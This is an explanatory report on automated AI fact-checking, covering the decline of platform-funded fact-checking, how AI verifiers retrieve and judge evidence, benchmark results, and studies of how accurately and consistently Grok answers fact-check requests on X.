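# Automated AI fact-checking as a single point of failure for public knowledge

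## What AI fact-checkers are and why a few of them matter

An AI fact-checker is a computer system that tells the public whether a claim, image or video is accurate. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X (formerly Twitter). A user who doubts a clip of a burning airport, for example, can reply to the post and ask Grok whether it is true. Within about a minute, Grok posts an answer in the same thread, usually with a sentence or two of reasons. Other people scrolling past see the answer alongside the clip, even though they didn't ask for it.

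An AI fact-checker's answer may be wrong. During the Israel-Iran conflict, Grok called a fabricated video of a damaged airport genuine, according to Policy Circle's *The collapse of trust*. Newspapers make similar mistakes, but a great many people now take their doubts to the same few AI systems, and it is unclear what other checks would catch those systems' errors. In this report, any such system is an *AI verifier*, and its conclusion on a claim (true, false, mixed, or not enough evidence) is a *verdict*.

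### Fact-checking before AI

Magazines have long checked articles before printing them; *The New Yorker* set up its fact-checking unit in 1927. In modern fact-checking, a journalist picks a claim that a politician or a viral post has already made, researches it, and publishes a verdict with the evidence. The practice emerged in the United States in the early 2000s, according to Dawn's *Meta’s policy reversal puts question mark on future of fact-checking* (2025), and PolitiFact, one of its landmarks, opened in 2007. The Duke Reporters’ Lab (2023), a university centre that tracks these projects, counted 11 sites in 2008 and 424 in 2022.

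Social media companies funded much of that growth. Lacourt (2025) recounts in *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme* that Mark Zuckerberg announced a partnership with outside fact-checkers in 2016, after critics accused Facebook of spreading falsehoods around Donald Trump's first election. The company, now Meta, paid them to review and rate posts. When a partner rated a post false, Meta attached a label and a link to the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people. Software then looked for copies of the same claim and labelled those too, a technique called claim matching, so one journalist's verdict could apply to far more posts than the journalist had seen. But Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) point out in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that Meta's rules barred its partners from checking political speech, although fact-checking had begun as a way to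 hold politicians to account.

There is some evidence that the programme worked. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, described a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris. One of them spent 18 months inside the fact-checking desk of the French news agency AFP and logged 944 hoax narratives. The researchers compared narratives the desk checked with similar ones it didn't check, and concluded that a fact-check can reduce a hoax's later reach on Facebook. This was not a clean experiment, because the desk had skipped some of the unchecked narratives when it couldn't find definitive evidence. Part of the effect may also have come from users choosing to share less, rather than from Meta's ranking penalty.

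By early 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, belonged to Meta's programme, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). On 7 January, Zuckerberg ended the programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, answered that Meta had always decided the rules and tools, and that fact-checkers "never censored anything". Meta replaced the US programme with Community Notes, a system X already ran. Users propose short corrections to posts, other users rate them, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

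The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) shows the effect on income. It surveyed 141 organisations that have signed the network's code of principles. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Some 38% of the organisations cut full-time staff during the year, and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Yet 62% said their audience had grown.

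The number of fact-checking projects has fallen much less than their funding. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 at the end of 2016. In 2025, three times as many projects stopped as started, for the first time in the Duke count. *The Washington Post* ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. Its managing director had called reliance on grants and short platform deals "a fragile model" in February 2025, in *The Future of Fact-Checking Isn’t Either/Or — It’s Both* (Orsek, 2025).

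### What Meta and Google still support in late 2026

Meta's programme is still running outside the United States. Indicator confirmed in January 2026 that the company had renewed many of its foreign contracts, often for significantly less money, but only to the end of 2026. PolitiFact (2026) reported from the fact-checkers' annual conference in Vilnius that many of the overseas programmes were still operating in June. It is unclear whether they will continue in 2027. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that Meta said it still worked with its two partners in Poland but would not comment on how long their agreements last.

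On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. During the test the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checkers continue as before, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta has given no date for the switch. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because the notes themselves often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

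How much of the earlier fact-checking Community Notes replace depends on what one counts. Meta reports more than 50,000 notes in the United States over about a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compared that with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025 alone. Mündges coordinates the European fact-checkers' network and so has a stake in the argument, and the two figures measure different things, since copies of one debunked claim can account for many labels. The comparison is still relevant because a Community Note applies to a single post, so a new note must be written and rated for each duplicate. A note also doesn't reduce how widely Meta distributes the post.

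Meta replies that on a given day it now labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did under the fact-checking programme. That may well be true, but the notes may still miss what professional fact-checkers would have caught. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found notes on politicians' posts, which Meta had put off limits to its fact-checkers, though not all of these notes were fact-checks.

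Google supported fact-checkers in a different way, at very little cost to itself. Fact-checkers added a short piece of code called ClaimReview to their articles, and Google used it to display the claim and the verdict in search results. Mantzarlis (2019), who worked at Google at the time, reported in *How we highlight fact checks in Search and Google News* that these displays appeared more than 11 million times a day. In June 2025 Google began to phase them out. A spokesperson told Poynter (2025) that this was a "minor cleanup" and that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the fact-checkers' pages. Traffic is an odd measure, because readers who saw the verdict in the results did not need to click. The generic results that replaced the labels omit the conclusion, as the British charity Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust*. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still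 documents a way for specialists and developers to search articles tagged with ClaimReview, and some fact-checkers now hope that chatbots will read the tags.

### Three kinds of AI verifier

As platforms withdrew, both fact-checkers and users turned to AI. According to Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, fact-checkers wanted speed and scale after the funding cuts, while users wanted to check things for themselves.

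The most familiar AI fact-checkers are chatbots that check claims when users ask. Grok replies publicly under a post, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer in private conversations, where nobody else sees the verdict or can object to it.

AI note writers are automated accounts that X allows to propose Community Notes. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees, but eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to an Indicator count that Mündges cites. Readers see these notes without having consulted an AI and may not realise that one wrote them.

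The third kind is used inside newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, where it searches for claims worth checking, gathers sources, translates, or matches new posts to old verdicts. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work by 2025, and only 5.1% used no AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. A journalist normally reviews the software's output before it reaches the public. Few organisations expect AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years, and their share fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

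### How many people use them

The broadest figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's 2026 survey, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The share was 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) noted that there was no growth in Britain or the United States.

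Fewer people use chatbots to judge what they read. Among the chatbot news users, 33% had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. That use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A second opinion is very useful in these places, and there may be few local alternatives.

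Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of those who don't use them for news. Many users don't regularly check the source. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Those who do click through, though, are more likely than search engine users to be verifying something.

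These numbers probably understate how many people encounter AI verdicts. The survey covered standalone chatbots and their use for news, so it would miss people who read Grok's answer to a stranger's question or an AI-written Community Note. It also covered using chatbots to judge sources, not particular claims. Nobody has a good worldwide figure for how many people use AI to judge particular claims.

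### What "single point of failure" means

Engineers call a part a *single point of failure* if its breakdown stops the whole system because nothing else can take over its work. A hospital that draws all its electricity through one cable and has no generator has such a part. A second cable helps unless it runs through the same trench, where one careless digger could cut both. The safety of a system therefore depends on whether a single event could disable all the backups, as well as on how many there are.

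Failures in AI verifiers put at risk the public's ability to find out whether a claim is true. The failure could be in one widely used verifier, or in several that make the same mistakes. An outage is less harmful than a wrong verdict, because everyone notices an outage and can look elsewhere, while a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one.

Whether such an error does serious damage depends first on how many people rely on the verifier. The Reuters Institute's 10% figure suggests that dependence on chatbots for news is still modest overall, but the share of AI-written notes on X suggests that it is already heavy in some places.

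The risk of a single point of failure also depends on whether independent alternatives exist. More than 400 fact-checking projects still operate, and people can ask a second chatbot. But the second chatbot may have learned from the same text and searched the same web pages as the first, and both may rely on articles by professional fact-checkers, whose funding is shrinking. An error in those shared sources could then mislead both chatbots.

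The remaining factor is how long an error stands before someone notices and corrects it. The engineering definition doesn't include this, and engineers measure the time to detect and repair a fault separately, but it matters a great deal for verdicts. A false verdict corrected in five minutes has misled few people, while one that stands for a week may have spread to other people's posts and articles, which the correction doesn't reach.

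Among the fact-checking organisations in Meta's programme that answered the network's question about income, 37.7% drew more than half of their 2025 revenue from Meta. They had few other buyers for their work and could not reverse Zuckerberg's decision. Even so, Ryan's count of projects was only about 4% lower in June 2026 than a year before, because most had grants or other income and because Meta had left only one country. Depending on one company exposed the field to a single decision but did not make collapse certain, and the same could be true of AI verifiers.

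The following sections examine how much people depend on chatbots, notes and newsroom tools, and how independent the verifiers are, given the errors and sources they share. They also use audits and appeals to assess how quickly mistakes are corrected.

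## How an AI system checks a claim, step by step

Most AI verifiers follow roughly the same procedure. The system picks out a claim, splits it into parts, searches for documents about each part, decides whether those documents support the claim, and writes an explanation. Some chatbots skip the search and answer from what they learned in training. Others search again if the first results seem inadequate, and X's AI note writer, the Community Writer, uses a version of this approach. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can cause errors in later steps.

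Suppose someone posts, "Eastmere council slashed its library budget by 40% in March 2025 and closed two branches. Disgraceful!" In this invented example, the post is accurate. At its March meeting, the council cut the budget from £5 million to £3 million and closed two branches.

### Finding the claim and splitting it

The system first turns the post into a sentence that evidence could confirm or contradict. It leaves out "disgraceful" because that is an opinion. A user who asks a chatbot about one particular post has already done most of the selection, but an organisation that monitors the news needs software to find claims to check. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the charity's tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday and score each claim by how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time.

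At this step, the software can miss a claim or misread one. If the post had said "they slashed the budget", the system would have had to work out who "they" were, and if it got this wrong, it would give a verdict on a claim that nobody made.

Next the system splits the claim into parts. The Eastmere post has three: the budget fell by 40%, the council decided this in March 2025, and two branches closed. Splitting helps because a single document rarely settles every part, and one wrong part can make the whole claim false. But a part can lose its context. "Two branches closed", without the town and the year, fits hundreds of articles. The post also implies that the budget cut caused the closures, which none of the three parts includes.

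### Writing queries and retrieving evidence

The system writes search queries for each part, often as questions such as "By how much did Eastmere council cut its library budget in 2025?" The wording matters a lot. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test on 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six claims, questions written by software found it for nine, and questions written by people found it for 16. An older model wrote the software's questions, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

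The user's wording can also affect the search, though apparently not by much. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues put 100 claims to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, posing either as a fact-checker or as someone who believed the claim. With the believer's wording, the share of GPT-4o's citations that went to low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, which is within the margin of error. Perplexity's share didn't rise.

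The system sends the queries to a search engine or a stored collection of documents and gets back a list of passages. Older search methods match keywords, while newer ones convert each text into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems combine the two, use another model to re-rank the results, and keep only a handful. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, for example, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) kept at most eight passages.

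This can go wrong in many ways. Software can't read some pages. The collection that Akhtar and colleagues built held an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, but only 593 of them yielded usable text. Matching by meaning can also mix up names, so a search about Eastmere might return a page about Westmere. When Full Fact used this method to compare claims, it often confused different people or places until the charity added software that recognises names.

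It might also return an out-of-date document about the right town. Suppose the top result is a newspaper article from January 2025, headed "Eastmere to cut library budget by 25% in March". The council later decided on a deeper cut, but only the minutes of the March meeting record this. The minutes rank ninth and the system keeps only the top eight passages, so it discards them.

### Judging the evidence

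A language model now receives the claim and the passages and chooses a label. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* reproduces the instructions given to GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, for this task. The model must answer "not supported" if any important part of the claim is missing from the evidence, or if a number, date or name is wrong. It must use only the evidence supplied.

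These instructions are sensible because they discourage the model from filling gaps with guesses. But they lead to a wrong verdict on the Eastmere claim. The article gives 25% and the post gives 40%, so the model rejects the claim, which is the correct conclusion from the text it has. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) shows that the model would be instructed to ignore the true figure even if it had learned it in training.

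*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case involving a real claim, that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a snippet about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%. The system labelled the claim "refuted", although the correct label was "supported".

The same researchers measured how much poor evidence can reduce accuracy. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 real claims three times, with identical instructions. It chose the right label 81.0% of the time from the claim alone, 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search, and 87.3% with evidence that human annotators had selected. With the option of a second round of searching, it reached only 47.6%.

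In this test, bad evidence was much worse than none. I would expect a smaller drop from a commercial chatbot, because its search engine is far better than keyword matching. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be cases where the model correctly answered "not enough evidence" to useless passages. The 81% is inflated, because the claims came from published fact-checks that the model may have seen in training.

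A model can misjudge a claim even when the evidence is good. Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims with a small model and made the evidence very easy to find. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The model had the right sentence and reasoned in writing that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no passage to back it.

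The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33, the model withheld a verdict, which researchers call *abstention*, and in the other 18 the safety rules overturned a definite verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same requests again, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. Their model is far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots, so these rates don't apply to those chatbots, but ten models from eight families showed the same kinds of abstention and overturned verdict.

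### Writing the explanation

In the last step, the system uses the verdict and the passages to write a few sentences for the reader, usually with links. The explanation can contradict the verdict, as the Labor Day reasoning did, or cite a page that doesn't support it. In the Eastmere case it would do neither. The reader would see something like "False: the council cut the budget by 25%", with a working link to a respectable newspaper. A reader who clicked the link would find the 25% figure and probably be satisfied.

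Checking whether sources are reputable therefore catches only some errors. The January article, for example, would have counted as credible. Of the cited sources that had a credibility rating, Vykopal and colleagues classed 71% (GPT-5) to 86% (Perplexity) as credible and only 1 to 2% as clearly not credible.

### Benchmarks and their labels

Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of claims with agreed labels. FEVER, from 2018, used claims that people had written from Wikipedia. It labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and the last label let systems abstain. But the claims were artificial, and Wikipedia was the only source.

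AVeriTeC, published in 2023, instead used 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). It also added a fourth label, for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. One example is a politician's claim in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. A later section discusses whether four labels are enough for disputed claims.

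In the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, the best system scored 33.17% under strict rules that counted a correct verdict only if the system had also found more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. Entrants could use only freely downloadable models, on one modest graphics processor, with a minute per claim. The winner scored 40% on claims about events and 17% on claims about numbers, although Akhtar and colleagues had described numerical claims as more straightforward to verify. It scored 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" and 6% on claims with conflicting evidence. Several teams scored zero on both.

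Scores from 2026 are higher, partly because they measure something easier. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports 76.9% accuracy on 491 AVeriTeC claims with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counting only the verdict. A program that answered "refuted" to every claim would score about 61%, because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. The system could consult instructions adapted from the published guidelines of AFP's fact-checkers. These instructions raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, mostly by improving its searches.

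On a benchmark made up mostly of false claims, a model could score quite well even if it labelled most true claims false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested commercial models with extended reasoning switched off or set low, and scored them by averaging their accuracy on true claims and on false ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.62 and 0.63, because they labelled 68 to 70% of the true claims false.

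Testing models on old claims also overstates how well they perform. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. Their benchmark adds new claims every quarter for this reason.

### Chatbots with and without curated evidence

In a larger study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined how giving chatbots good evidence affects their fact-checking. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on political claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked information.

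The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each of the six ratings gets a score that combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with what share of the claims deserving that rating receive it. Macro F1 is the average of the six scores, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

| What the model had to work with | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and speaker only, standard models | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
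| Claim and speaker only, reasoning models | 0.06 higher on average, sometimes lower |
| Web search, GPT-4o | 0.50 higher than without search |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | 0.35 higher than without search |
| Web search, Google's Gemini models | Lower than the standard versions |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, best standard model | 0.90 |

In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center summarised the result as a case for better evidence over smarter models. The scores fit that reading. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when it was given up to nine summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles. Search helped OpenAI's models greatly, while the Gemini models rarely cited any web page.

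The 0.90 needs a large caveat, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict. When a model was given six summaries, the matching one was among them for 98% of claims, so a model could do very well by finding that summary and copying its verdict. This is essentially claim matching, which is useful to automate but reveals little about how a model would handle a claim that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models lack the right information more than the ability to reason about it. They may be right, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

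The web search results have a milder form of the same problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably score higher without help, but they still rely on professional fact-checkers. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, 89.5% of GPT-5's answers cited at least one fact-checking site.

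### Checking images and video

If the Eastmere post also included a photograph of a boarded-up library, the system would have to check whether the photograph is authentic, whether it shows what the post implies, whether the text is true, and whether the post as a whole leaves out something important. Rothermel and colleagues score these separately. A genuine photograph of a library in another town, taken in 2019, would pass on authenticity but fail on context.

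The main technique is reverse image search, in which the system submits a picture and gets back web pages containing the same or a similar picture. If the same photograph appears on a page from 2019, it can't show closures in 2025. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reverse image search was used in checking 67% of the claims in its test set. Systems can also look in the picture for clues such as a street sign or a landmark, or try to trace who first published it.

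Images are harder to check than text, mainly because a picture carries little information about its origin. A new photograph may have no earlier copy online, and an image made by AI has no original to find, so an empty search result proves very little. If the search finds an older copy, the system still has to read the page around it correctly and get the date right. With video, the system must also choose which frames to search, and genuine footage can have a fake soundtrack.

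The best entry in the image contest run by Cao and colleagues scored 0.5455, against 0.1136 for the organisers' baseline. The winning score for text in 2025 was lower, but the two aren't comparable because the image contest set a lower threshold for evidence and allowed outside search engines, and 78% of its test claims were false.

AI systems now seem to have less trouble seeing what is in a picture than finding out where it came from. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a task in which models judged scientific claims against tables and figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.8 points lower with figures than with tables, compared with a gap of 14.4 points for a smaller open model. But the models were given the relevant figure, so they didn't have to trace its source.

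### Should anyone ask a model "is this true?"

Full Fact's AI team argued in February 2025 that nobody should ask a model whether a claim is true. The answer depends on knowledge of the world and on reasoning, they wrote, and no model could reliably provide it. The team never asks models this, but does ask them who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text itself contains the answer.

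Part of this argument is out of date. A verifier with a search tool turns a question about the world into a question about whether the passages it finds support the claim. That is close to the sort of question Full Fact was happy to ask, and strong models now answer it well. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.3% when given the right evidence, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks. When Usmanova and colleagues had two AI models review 40 errors from several systems, both attributed 38% to wrong or debatable labels. People are not perfectly consistent either. Annotators for the 2025 AVeriTeC contest could qualify with just over 50% accuracy on verdicts in their training exercises.

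Chatbots can also do well on claims that others have already checked. *Althea* (2026) compared chatbots on ten such claims, and ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the correct verdict on all ten, while Perplexity missed two. Ten claims is a very small sample, but the result suggests that asking a chatbot to check a claim can be useful.

The other part of Full Fact's argument is stronger, because somebody still has to find the right passages. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small, hand-picked collections with all of Wikipedia and large web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate searching didn't restore it. A fact-checker who saw the January article about Eastmere could ring the council and ask what it had decided in March. An AI verifier can normally use only the online material that its search returns.

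I think the question is reasonable when good evidence has already been published and a poor one when it hasn't, as is often the case with breaking news. Users usually can't tell which situation they are in. A system should tell them by abstaining when it lacks evidence, but the systems tested so far often answer when they should abstain or abstain when they should answer. The 2025 contest entries scored between 0 and 10% on claims that called for "not enough evidence", while the system Pavlíček and colleagues built often gave that answer even when it had the complete evidence.

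## Chatbots that answer fact-check requests on social media

Users ask Grok about a post on X by replying to it and tagging @grok, often adding just "is this true?". Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has a similar bot called @AskPerplexity. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, advised readers not to trust the bots as fact-checkers, even though it noticed that many of the bots' answers cited fact-checkers, including BOOM itself.

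On 7 March 2025, X added a feature that lets users request fact-checks from Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers roughly the first twelve weeks and reports a median response time of 2.7 minutes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the median had fallen to 59 seconds by early 2026. However, X now limits answers to paying subscribers when demand is high. Demand probably peaks during major news events, so people without a subscription may lose access when they most want it.

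Other platforms mostly keep these conversations private. Meta AI on Instagram, for example, answers only the person who asks, according to Bobek and colleagues. It is unclear whether Meta or TikTok now offers a public equivalent. Almost all the research on public AI verdicts is based on X.

### Who asks, and about what

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They have revised the paper several times. The count was almost 1.4 million in an early version, 1,671,841 in the February 2026 version and, according to Wack and Warren, 1,555,275 in the newest version, which appeared in September 2026 under the title *Fact-checking using AI*.

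In the February version, fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues found a higher share, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok. They used an AI model to sort the exchanges by purpose and included every language, so the two studies probably differ in what they count as a request. The most common purpose was getting general information, at 36.6%. More than half of the prompts were in languages other than English, so a count of English requests misses much of the demand.

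Use seems to have stayed high. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the questions sent to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained one of a few phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 questions, which implies about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, put the total at tens of thousands of users a day.

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. The questions were mainly about politics, economics and current events. Users from both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or crowds found the same difference, so a bias specific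 to the bots probably doesn't fully explain it.

Some people tag Grok to mock a post's author rather than because they doubt the post. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort the questions, and it classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or not really questions. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. These shares measure different things, but most of the requests look sincere by either measure.

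It is harder to tell how many people rely on Grok regularly. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users tagged it only once. This probably overstates the share of one-time users, because they sampled Grok's replies, and someone who tagged Grok ten times might easily appear in the sample only once. Their data also come from the feature's first months, when many people were trying it out.

### How far the answers travel

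Grok's answers are public, but few people see a typical one. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions (appearances on a screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. Almost 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, where casual readers may never see them.

A median doesn't reflect the few answers that many people read, or what happens when people cite Grok's verdict elsewhere or the author of a post uses Grok to look credible. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an account posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in June 2025 and challenged users to verify it with Grok. The video got more than 6.8 million views. One wrong answer with 44 impressions does little harm. The larger risk is that Grok makes the same mistake for everyone who asks about a popular post.

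Grok writes a new answer to each question, so it can also contradict itself. Wack and Warren's data include 233 posts that Grok called true in one reply and false in another. These are 1.2% of the 19,042 posts that received a definite verdict. Most of the 19,042 received only one verdict, and among those that received more than one, the share with contradictory verdicts must have been at least 5%.

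The wording of a question can also change the answer. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed an argument over a post that compared two Indian states. Grok and Perplexity both endorsed the post. When another user reworded the question, Perplexity gave a different response, and a still more detailed prompt produced the caveat that a direct comparison of the two states might be misleading. Anyone who saw only the first two answers would have had what looked like independent confirmation of the post.

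### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To test the bots, Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the queried posts. In the newest version, three fact-checkers rated each post as true, false or uncertain. The results have changed quite a lot since February:

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
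| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok and Perplexity (57.7%) both agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. By September, Grok's gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4. Agreement among the fact-checkers fell by 4.7 points, which accounted for more of that change than the 3.4-point rise in Grok's agreement with them. With samples this small, chance alone could move any of these figures by several points. The September result suggests that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, but it doesn't establish that Grok-3 was as good as the fact-checkers.

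The 57.9% figure measures how often Grok agreed with fact-checkers, not how often it was right. The fact-checker may be wrong when the two disagree, and both may be wrong when they agree. If fact-checkers often disagree with each other, even a perfect verifier will get a mediocre score.

These agreement rates give a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose each fact-checker picks the correct label with probability *p*, errs independently of the others, and is equally likely to pick either of the two wrong labels when it errs. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2, which equals 59.3% when *p* is about 75%. Under the same assumptions, a verifier that was always right would match these fact-checkers only 75% of the time, and one that matched them 57.9% of the time would be right in about 73% of cases.

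The 73% is not a real estimate of Grok's accuracy, because the assumptions behind it are too simple. People who read the same articles will share some errors, and many disagreements are probably between "false" and "uncertain" rather than between "false" and "true". But human disagreement still limits what such a test can show. Adding posts would make the percentages more precise without raising that limit. To raise it, the fact-checkers would need to discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict, or researchers would need to choose claims whose truth later became clear.

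Measured agreement between Grok and Perplexity also depends heavily on how uncertain cases are treated. In the February version of Renault and colleagues' paper, the two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts both rated. When Wack and Warren asked Perplexity's search model to judge posts that Grok had already answered, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

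These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wack and Warren's rates leave out posts that either system called mixed or that Perplexity couldn't resolve. In the February data, one bot said "true" and the other "false" on 13.6% of posts. Counting only definite verdicts there too would raise agreement to at most 79.5%. The bots therefore mostly differ over whether the evidence justifies a definite answer, though 13.6% is still a high rate of direct contradiction. They may also both be wrong when they agree.

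### The bot on X and the model behind it

The February version also compared the bot on X with versions of Grok that developers use through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

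The reason is unclear. The bot has to answer quickly inside a thread, and it has a deliberately humorous persona, as Bobek and colleagues note. It may also have used a different version of the model or different search results. Testing Grok through the API may overstate how well it works for people who tag it on X.

With other chatbots, the error may go the other way. After Full Fact reported in August 2026 that several chatbots had got viral claims wrong, Google objected that the charity had tested outdated Gemini models through a developer channel that most people don't use. Google said when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, so the results can't show what an ordinary user would have seen earlier. But Google's general point is fair and applies to many of the benchmark results in the previous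 section.

### What the answers contain

Grok usually gives a definite verdict. Wack and Warren used a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's answers on 24,439 posts. By Claude's count, Grok judged the claim true in 40.0% of cases, false in 37.9% and mixed in 20.0%, and declined to judge in 2.1%. The last figure is probably too low, because two people who sorted 100 of the same replies found seven and six in which Grok declined, while Claude found one. Even a rate of 7% would mean that Grok seldom declines.

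Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence at all. Most users therefore can't check Grok's verdict without starting their own search, even if it rests on good evidence. These figures fit poorly with BOOM's impression that many answers cite fact-checkers, although BOOM was describing only a handful of answers.

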